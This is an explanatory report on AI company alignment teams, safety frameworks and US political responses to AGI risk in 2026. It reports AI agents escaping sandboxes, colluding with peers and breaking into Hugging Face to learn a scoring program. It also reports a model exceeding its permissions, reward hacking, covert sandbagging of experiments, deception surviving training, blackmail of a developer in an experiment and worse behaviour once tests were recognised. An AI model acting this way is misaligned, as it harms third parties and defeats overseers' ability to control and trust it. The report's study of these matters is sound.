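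The new safeguards did not prevent the September incident. OpenAI then had teams of its own agents try to escape their restricted environments, and some succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could easily use without its monitors noticing. It resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* adds that METR and Redwood Research, which had found further weaknesses in an earlier review, had not verified the company's fixes.

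In late September the Wall Street Journal also reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. This decision is better evidence of restraint than the pauses, because OpenAI held back a product before customers could use it.

#### Safety cases and outside assessors

OpenAI has also started to rely on safety cases. The self-improvement role it has advertised involves maintaining and strengthening them and looking for overlooked risks. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, partly to complement these safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, including that training gave the models no incentive to undermine their developers and that monitors could detect reasoning about doing so.

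In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi thinks these assessors are good and have useful work to do. But he argues that their access falls far short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September, which was to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. None of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

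### A return and three dismissals

Aleksander Madry, the first head of Preparedness, agreed to return to OpenAI a few months after leaving in May 2026. Infobae reports that he will work with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, on how the pace of AI progress should affect the company's strategy. Madry said that he had left to make AI more useful to people, but that safety now had to be a central priority. Neither man gave Madry's formal title, so it isn't clear what he will be able to decide. David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany major releases, left in early October. He published an essay calling OpenAI's culture broken.

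On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 position paper on monitoring written reasoning before they joined the company. According to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal.

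OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for breaking clear rules on handling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. In a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter, but gave no details.

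The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, and that OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Greenblatt also denies leaking anything. Their accounts of what managers told them differ:

- Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says that managers objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.
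- Balesni says managers told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared his proposal on readable reasoning with Greenblatt, but says that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and that he first removed company secrets.
- Wang says managers accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

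Outsiders can't determine whether the dismissals were justified while OpenAI keeps its findings private. The company said it had not approved the use of Signal, and Korbak defended disappearing messages as normal security practice, so some breach of the rules is plausible even if no secret got out. Justified or not, the dismissals could make other staff avoid outside researchers altogether if they don't know which conversation got a colleague fired. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to speak to outside researchers.

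In a similar case in April 2024, a month before Superalignment ended, OpenAI fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* names them as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was on the team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had worked on it and helped write the weak-to-strong paper. Aschenbrenner disputed the allegation and, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

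### A separate team or one inside training

Superalignment is the most obvious test of whether alignment work does better in a separate team. The team appears to have failed, but it probably lacked compute and authority of its own. According to Fortune's sources, it never received the compute that was supposed to make it independent, and it had no publicly known power to stop a training run.

The best argument for such a team is that long-term research tends to lose out when it shares a budget with products. No product in 2023 needed weak-to-strong training, so a group that had to improve the next release would have had little reason to study it. The current Alignment Oversight team plans its projects over three to six months, which is sensible for building monitors but too short for a problem that OpenAI once expected to take four years. A separate budget is also easier to check. Fortune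 could report a broken promise because OpenAI had named a figure, and nobody could do the same if the compute were spread across a dozen research groups.

Independence also matters in judging whether a model is safe. Under the July arrangement, the head of safety reports to an executive who is also responsible for research. If the evidence about a model is unclear, that executive has to weigh a possible danger against a definite delay to her own department's work. Even a conscientious person might give the delay too much weight.

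The best argument for working inside the training groups is that many decisions about alignment are small technical choices that engineers make during training, such as whether a grader can see the model's reasoning or whether a test environment has a loophole. A separate team might hear about these choices only after the model has learned from them. Researchers close to the training run can also fix the problems they find, as they did when they taught the long-running model to remember its instructions. Methods developed elsewhere may not transfer. The method that Anthropic's agents devised on small models made no measurable difference in a production model.

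Integration can also protect the safety budget. If a training run can't start without monitoring, monitoring is part of the cost of the run, and safety staff don't have to argue for it each quarter. OpenAI's new rules come close to this, though they protect spending on safeguards and not on long-term research.

The pauses since July show that a company with this structure can stop training at considerable cost, but not that the structure was the reason. OpenAI's leaders were also under heavy public pressure to act after the attack on Hugging Face. The attack came within days of the merger, too soon to blame or credit the merger for it. The dismissals aren't clear evidence for either side, because a separate team would have had the same employer and probably the same rules about outsiders.

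Researchers who develop alignment methods benefit from working close to the training runs, provided that somebody protects their time for longer projects. But the people who decide whether a model is safe enough to continue should not also be responsible for finishing it on schedule. OpenAI already has a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee that could make that decision. In August, it announced that its largest run would wait for more evidence of alignment, but it did not say who would judge that evidence or what result would keep the run on hold.

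## Alignment teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers

Anthropic's Alignment Science team works on steering and controlling powerful future AI systems and on evaluating their risks. Its researchers who study how models become misaligned also help assess new models before release. Google DeepMind has a similar team, which since 2024 has focused more on getting its work into Google's own systems. Most other large developers disclose far less about who does this work.

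### What Anthropic's team studies

Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a job advertisement that was online in January 2026, lists seven subjects the team works on, starting with scalable oversight. The other six are AI control, automated alignment research, alignment assessments before release, stress-testing by deliberately building misaligned models, defences against misuse, and whether models have interests that deserve moral weight. A new researcher might test debate with reinforcement learning, or train a model to defeat one of Anthropic's safety techniques and measure how well it does.

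The team's recent work leans towards finding misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists 19 articles for January to July 2026. By a rough count, eight expose bad behaviour or test tools for exposing it, and two or three concern supervising work that people cannot check.

Stress-testing uses a model with a known fault to check whether a detection method finds it. In January 2024 the team trained models to act maliciously in secret, and some of the deception survived alignment training. Three months later the team reported that simple probes could detect when such a model was about to misbehave. But a probe that detects a planted fault may miss one that arises on its own, as Wen and colleagues found with ordinary RLHF.

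In March 2026 the team released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours, for comparing auditing methods. The team's pre-release audit had already caught models it had trained to sabotage Anthropic openly, but open sabotage is easier to detect. In 2025 the team found that models could deliberately do poor work on machine-learning experiments without alerting a monitor that had only a basic prompt. This is a problem for the plan to hand alignment research to AI agents, because a sabotaged experiment can look like an ordinary failure.

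Anthropic also runs a Fellows Program, which began as a pilot in December 2024 to speed up safety research and train new researchers. Fellows helped run the April 2026 study of automated weak-to-strong research.

### From a finding to a release decision

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) defends eight claims about misalignment in high-stakes settings. The third is that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how it trained these models, and the team's alignment assessment.

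Anthropic rates hidden misalignment "unlikely" on two of these four lines of evidence and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two, so none supports a rating of "very unlikely" by itself. The four may also share a flaw of the kind Bowkis and colleagues warned about, because a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could distort both the new assessment and the record of earlier models. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

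Several other claims concern what would happen if a model were misaligned, and they rely on monitoring, restricted environments and code review. Anthropic also reviews a model before its own staff start using it, since a model inside an AI company could influence how its successors are trained. The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may catch errors but is hardly independent. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

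Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a Risk Report to explain whether the company believes the benefits of training or releasing its models justify the risks. A bad alignment result therefore counts against a release but doesn't automatically stop it. Until February 2026, the policy contained an automatic stop for models that were too capable for Anthropic's safeguards.

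### What version 3.0 changed about pausing

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's frontier safety framework. The first version, from September 2023, consisted of conditional promises. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

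Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It says it cannot commit to following the second standard alone, but it has made some commitments to follow it if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Two rows from version 3.4 show the difference.

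| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do regardless | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Companies rely heavily on AI systems that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage | Report on the systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a catastrophe |
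| AI systems automate or dramatically speed up research by top teams | Log and analyse all critical AI development, assess alignment, research stronger security, and publish externally reviewed reports | Make a strong argument that the models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves, and that neither states nor insiders can misuse them |

Anthropic expects to keep meeting the industry standard in the first row but does not guarantee it. It would consider the second threshold reached if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation had plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if better hardware and methods together normally gave a ninefold gain in a year, the doubled pace would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In November 2026 the Financial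 Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a machine-written summary in Swedish. If that is right, Anthropic may already consider a further threshold reached.

#### Anthropic's reasons

One reason for the change was that the thresholds were unclear in practice. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. A laboratory trial gives better evidence but takes so long that more powerful models are available by the time it ends. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it found that ambiguous results did not persuade them.

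A single company may also be unable to implement some safeguards for later levels. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research institute, describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

The central argument is that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which gives an insider's personal views, says the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not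 make similar ones.

#### The criticism

Companies have the most reason to abandon a promise to pause when pausing would be expensive, which is also when the promise matters most. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and they urged Anthropic to reverse its decision. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, said companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

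Anthropic is right that if it paused alone, it could leave AI development to less careful companies. But every leading developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will stop first. The old promise was also easier to check, because outsiders could ask whether the safeguards existed and, if not, whether Anthropic had paused. The trouble with the biology tests shows that there was still room for dispute, but much less than there is over whether benefits exceed risks.

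In exchange, Anthropic discloses more. It publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and sets public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The goals are not binding, but outsiders can track Anthropic's progress on them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one of them in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system that looks for ways to get past its biological weapons filters.

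Later in 2026 Anthropic slowed down anyway. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it now moved more than 100 others. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said no incident had prompted the delay. Six weeks matters when the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. But Anthropic chose when the delay would start and end, so it is not a substitute for a promise to pause, which is meant to apply when a company would rather continue.

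### Google DeepMind's two lines of defence

The AGI Safety and Alignment Team is Google DeepMind's main group working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The 2025 plan by Shah and colleagues sets out two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is better oversight and training, so that the model learns the intended goal. The second is AI control, which places monitoring and restrictions around the model in case the first fails.

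Most of the subteams that Shah and Farquhar describe in their July 2026 summary fit this plan. Amplified Oversight and Deep Alignment work on the first line of defence, and Agent Control and Monitorability works on the second. The interpretability and alignment evaluation subteams look for signs that a model is misaligned. A Frontier Safety group works with other parts of Google to assess severe risks. Causal Alignment, a small theoretical programme, studies how much experiments can reveal about an agent's beliefs and goals.

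The Amplified Oversight team works mostly on debate, but it has also studied simpler ways to help human judges. Evidence found by an AI system helped people a lot when they checked facts in a model's output. Also showing them the system's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and lower their accuracy.

The subteam has also tried myopic optimization, which does not need a better overseer. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the agent when the program passes, so it can learn to write easy tests. With myopic optimization, the agent's only reward for the tests comes from an overseer who judges whether they look useful when they are written. The agent gains nothing later from making them easy, even if the overseer would never have noticed the trick. However, the agent can learn only long-term plans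 whose value the overseer can foresee.

#### What reached production

Shah and Farquhar say that the team now focuses more on getting its work into production. It used to avoid the current priorities of Gemini's developers because working on them took a lot of effort and they seemed a poor guide to future risks. It changed course because today's models are probably similar to the ones that will greatly speed up AI research. Deep Alignment now works with the Gemini teams on training methods that should also suit later models.

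Google DeepMind's interpretability subteam also shifted toward applied work. It had focused on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand, but got mostly negative results when it applied them to practical tasks. It then helped add probes to Gemini to detect misuse. The team has also worked with Google's security staff to build monitors into the AI agents that employees use.

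These examples suggest that choosing a safety technique can be easier than getting it into a product. Shah and Farquhar describe adding the probes as a complex change because it affected so many parts of Google's systems. They credit the company's Frontier Safety Framework with getting that work started well before the probes were needed. Among the methods for training an aligned model, only Deep Alignment's work had clearly reached Gemini, since the probes address misuse and the monitors belong to the second line of defence. The debate experiments were still unpublished in July.

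The team has found it hard to test for misalignment. Shah and Farquhar say that a project on alignment tests is usually either important or feasible, but rarely both. For example, automated audits are feasible but may reveal little about a model that deliberately hides its goals. The team therefore also builds tests from real uses of a model, which the model is less likely to recognise as tests. When Gemini did recognise a test, it sometimes behaved worse rather than better, because it took the exercise to be a test of strategic skill.

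### Meta, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and the Chinese developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes the broadest comparison of other developers' safety practices. Its reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Meta has published a safety framework that covers loss of control over AI, but the reviewers said the company was suppressing dissent among staff, including by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

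Among the Chinese developers, Alibaba divides safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and a company-wide security team, and it discloses more about its models' tendency to misbehave than its peers do. Z.ai has built some safety research into its products. Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek have not published safety frameworks, and the reviewers criticised all three for relying on Chinese regulation instead of developing their own plans for highly advanced systems.

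The institute did not grade Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever co-founded the company in 2024 after leaving OpenAI. The institute's assessments of Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies mention no team devoted to scalable oversight, but they cover each company broadly and could easily miss a small research group.

#### The safety index

For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They could weight the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

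| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety framework | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | B− |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D− |
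| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D− |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades. A C starts at 2.0 and a C+ at 2.3, so OpenAI just missed a C+ and Google DeepMind barely earned its C. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition, which may reflect a very small change in its score.

The index mostly measures what companies make public, so a company that does good work but publishes nothing would score badly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that four of the nine, Mistral, DeepSeek, xAI and Alibaba, left the institute's survey unanswered. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, a French developer of models that anyone can download and modify, told AFP that the framework does not suit its approach. The institute also stopped collecting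 evidence on 3 June, before OpenAI's July reorganisation and the attack on Hugging Face. Even so, these limits alone are unlikely to explain differences as large as the one between Anthropic and xAI.

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a tracker in December 2026 that tests models instead of grading their makers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0.8 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it read. A single grade for each company would hide such differences between models and between tests.

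### Comparing the three largest programmes

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Steer and control powerful future AI, and evaluate its risks | Reduce existential risk from AI by technical means | Spread over several teams, from monitoring agents to training models to admit failures |
| Reporting line | Alignment jobs advertised under AI research and engineering | Unclear which body could halt a release without top executives | Safety teams report to the vice president of research and safety |
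| Resources disclosed | More than 100 extra staff moved to safety work in late 2026 | More than 70 outside projects advised in two years, but no headcount in the 2026 summary | Monitoring that adds about 20 per cent to the compute for the work it covers |
| Publication | Research blog and regular risk reports | Research papers and safety framework reports | Research papers and system cards |
| Influence on releases | Alignment assessments feed into risk reports | Risk assessments under the Frontier Safety Framework | Safety Advisory Group reviews, which company leaders can override |

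The resource figures can't be compared, because Anthropic's transfers include security staff and OpenAI's monitoring mostly catches misbehaviour by current models. None of the three figures shows how much a company spends on supervising systems that people can't check. Anthropic explains most fully how alignment evidence enters its decisions, while OpenAI has the most dramatic record of stopping work after a failure. At all three companies, executives appear to make the final decision on releases.

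### Whether alignment can be solved, and whether that would be enough

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, published in November, Großmann (2026) argues that even the best alignment team could not deliver what many people expect of it. The paper is about alignment in general, not any particular developer's research. He accepts that developers can align a system with a narrow goal under restricted conditions, but denies that they can guarantee aligned behaviour in open-ended use or that such a guarantee would make society safe.

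#### Aligned with what

Großmann's first objection is that human intentions and values conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI. If people decide what they intended only after something has gone wrong, they can call almost any harm misalignment. He thinks the target of alignment should be fixed in advance. Developers already try to do this by writing down how their models should behave, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude.

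This makes alignment testable, but the documents are far from complete. In October 2025, Anthropic's researchers asked models from four companies more than 300,000 questions involving conflicts of values. They found thousands of cases in which the written rules contradicted themselves or allowed more than one reading.

#### Whether anyone can guarantee it

The second objection, from computer science, is that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever do something harmful. Even simple properties of ordinary neural networks are very hard to determine. Großmann adds that small failure rates matter at scale. A model that handles 100 million tasks a day and fails once in a million will fail about 100 times a day.

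Großmann's worst-case mathematical results rule out a universal certificate of alignment, which neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind claims to have. He acknowledges that they don't rule out an argument about one model in one setting, which is the kind a developer needs. Similarly, programmers often prove that a particular program will eventually stop, even though no procedure can tell this for every program.

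Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published plans in 2025 for dealing with misalignment that training doesn't prevent. Anthropic's "Putting up Bumpers" argued that even if researchers can't solve alignment, they can learn to catch and fix misalignment. Google DeepMind's plan includes a second line of defence that assumes training may have failed. This approach suits mistakes that developers can notice and reverse, but not a first mistake that is irreversible. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that "detection is not prevention", which is much the same criticism.

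#### Whether it would be enough

Großmann's third objection is that a system can behave badly even when each of its parts behaves well. Anthropic researchers found some evidence for this in April 2026, when teams of AI agents produced more effective but less ethical solutions than single agents did. During the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents noted that the attack was outside its task, then wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Neither case proves the point, because nobody had shown that the individual agents were fully aligned.

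Harm can also come from how people and institutions respond to a system. Großmann gives the example of software that sends police to wherever officers have recorded the most crime. The additional police record more crime there, so the software sends more police, even if every record is accurate.

Developers don't claim that aligning their own models would be enough. Anthropic wrote in its scaling policy that the overall risk depends on what several companies do, and used this to justify dropping its promise to pause. But its risk reports cover its own models, and no company's alignment team can assess how its agents will behave among millions of agents from other developers.

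Großmann's argument is strongest against waiting for someone to solve alignment before taking other precautions. He says alignment teams' research remains useful for controlling risk, but he also wants developers and public institutions to monitor AI systems' effects on society after release and to hold the people who deploy AI agents accountable for those effects. In-house teams can help with the monitoring, but they have no authority to hold deployers accountable.

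## How AGI risk became a concern of governments

Governments, unlike a company's alignment team, can make rules for every developer and enforce them. Officials first have to pay attention to the risk, which can mean three things. They may mention AGI, perhaps only as a prize to win before a rival does. They may accept that people could lose control of very capable AI. Or they may act on that possibility with a law, an order or public money. Governments have not moved steadily from one to the next. The United States acted on loss of control in 2023 and reversed itself in 2025. In 2026 its politicians talked about the danger far more than before, but by December Congress had not agreed on a law.

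### Warnings and an executive order, 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI testified before a Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's earlier warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant its effect on jobs. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

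Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement to the European Parliament that September. President Joe Biden described an Oval Office meeting about whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning", according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*.

The subject was still awkward in the U.S. Senate, where a working group held nine closed forums on AI with, by its own count, more than 150 experts. One participant, the physicist Max Tegmark, had organised an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. He told the Washington Examiner that when he tried to raise superintelligence, a fellow speaker advised against discussing it. The forum on 6 December did discuss it, and its title included the words "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Omaar (2023), in *Statement to the US Senate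 AI Insight Forum*, traced most such scenarios to fears of a "God-like AI", a phrase from the investor Ian Hogarth, whom the British government had by then put in charge of its AI taskforce.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. The order explicitly addressed loss of control, since the models it covered included those that could escape human control through deception. But the next president could cancel the order, and Congress passed nothing more durable. Roll Call (2024) reported in June that Congress had not fast-tracked any of the proposals for supervising advanced AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who helped lead the House task force on AI, said he and his colleagues were still gathering data on some of the risks.

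### AGI as a prize, 2024 and 2025

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress, in its leading recommendation, to fund a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI before China did. The commission expected AGI to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Few official bodies had taken the technology so seriously, but the commission's recommendation reflected little concern about whether anyone could control it.

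Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he ordered officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

Rivalry with China also led Congress to discuss loss of control again. In June 2025 the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". According to thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* and warning of a rogue AI army. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, calling artificial superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". She asked whether the whole world might have to contain a system that escaped the control of every country, including the United States.

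Republicans asked similar questions. Nathaniel Moran of Texas asked about the risks of AI that automates AI research, and Neal Dunn of Florida raised an experiment in which Claude tried to blackmail its developer. Dusty Johnson of South Dakota said that anybody who felt no urgency "is not paying attention". Yet in the same week the Senate was considering a measure to withhold some federal broadband money from states that regulated AI, which it voted down 99 to 1 on 1 July.

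#### Counting the members who take AGI seriously

*What Washington Says About AGI* tried to measure how seriously every member of Congress takes AGI. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search for each member's public statements on AI, and GPT-4o to score each member. About 20 members of the 535-seat Congress clearly took AGI seriously, and they were split almost evenly between the parties. Claude found no substantial statement about AI of any kind from 151 members.

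The scores are noisy, and the author checked only some of them. The count also probably predates the surge of September 2026. It is useful mainly because it distinguishes members who mention AGI from those who accept that people could lose control of it. Of the 21 members the author names, seven were mostly or only worried about losing a race with China. Counting mentions of "AGI" would group these seven with members who fear extinction. Statements also don't predict votes, since a member can express deep concern about AI and still object to every bill that addresses it.

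### The summer and autumn of 2026

Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* reports that Congress paid more attention after Anthropic declined to release its model Claude Mythos to the public, saying it was too powerful. But members still worried about very different things. At a House discussion in April, one member asked about pornographic images of real people, and another worried that an AI system might, on moral grounds, stop American forces from killing an enemy, according to an article on the website of Rep. Min's office.

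#### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. Some of them escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that developers use to store and share AI models and code. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

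Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably done it. This delay may trouble people worried about oversight more than the break-in itself, because OpenAI could not have stopped an attack it did not know about.

OpenAI's discovery gave legislators an example from outside a laboratory. Three days later, Lieu and Moran introduced a bill to require an off switch for advanced AI, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In early August the Trump administration introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models before release, though The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reported that its terms remained unclear. On 3 September Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont,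 announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

#### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic on 8 September after four months. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving systems, and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that he gave up his Anthropic equity. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans. Hubinger put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*.

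Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes a single day's proposals. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted a federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aircraft. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told Altman that a Senate subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI urged congressional offices that day to pass legislation, according to a Punchbowl News report that IAPP cites.

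On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Two days later Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators. On 16 September three House Republicans and seven Democrats asked congressional leaders to advance AI legislation urgently. Their letter, reported by Common Dreams, called the Hugging Face attack and similar events "warning shots".

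The House had only four working days left before the election campaign, and neither party had agreed on a plan. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Senate Republicans had barely discussed AI at their policy lunch on 15 September. Congress then left for the campaign without passing anything. One possible reason is that at least 105 members or their close families held investments in AI companies or their suppliers, according to Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested*. But some heavily invested members have supported stronger rules, and there was hardly time to pass any bill.

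### The case against the alarm

Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" on 14 September. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He also said the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. But he had earlier supported off switches, and in late September he signed a voluntary accord with AI companies that included outside audits.

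Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in television interviews on 13 September that Congress was less qualified than the developers to write rules for AI, and that emergency legislation would make the United States lose the race to China. Two days later he said that companies "can self-police", and should slow down if they wanted to.

Johnson's doubt about Congress's expertise is reasonable. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Congress needed to understand AI better, though this member also thought that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of the people who make them. Johnson's argument about China is stronger against a ban or a long pause than against most of the bills, which would have required tests, reports or an off switch while development continued. His faith in self-policing is harder to defend. Anthropic had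 dropped its promise to pause because it feared that less careful competitors would not pause, and a company in that position may want to slow down but be unwilling to do so alone.

Other critics questioned the motives behind the warnings. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI and donate to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision was his own. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group supporting Trump's AI agenda, called the push for regulation "naked political activism". Cruz acknowledged the danger itself, however, and said on television the same week that "this is scary stuff".

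Developers may also benefit from the alarm, since talk of enormous power advertises their products and strict rules may be easier for a rich company to follow than for a small competitor. Critics have some grounds for suspicion, because OpenAI and others say publicly that they welcome sensible rules but, according to the Hindustan Times, have at times privately warned against rules they consider too burdensome. Marks said that developers carry on partly because of commercial incentives and partly because they believe that less responsible companies would otherwise get ahead, according to Common Dreams.

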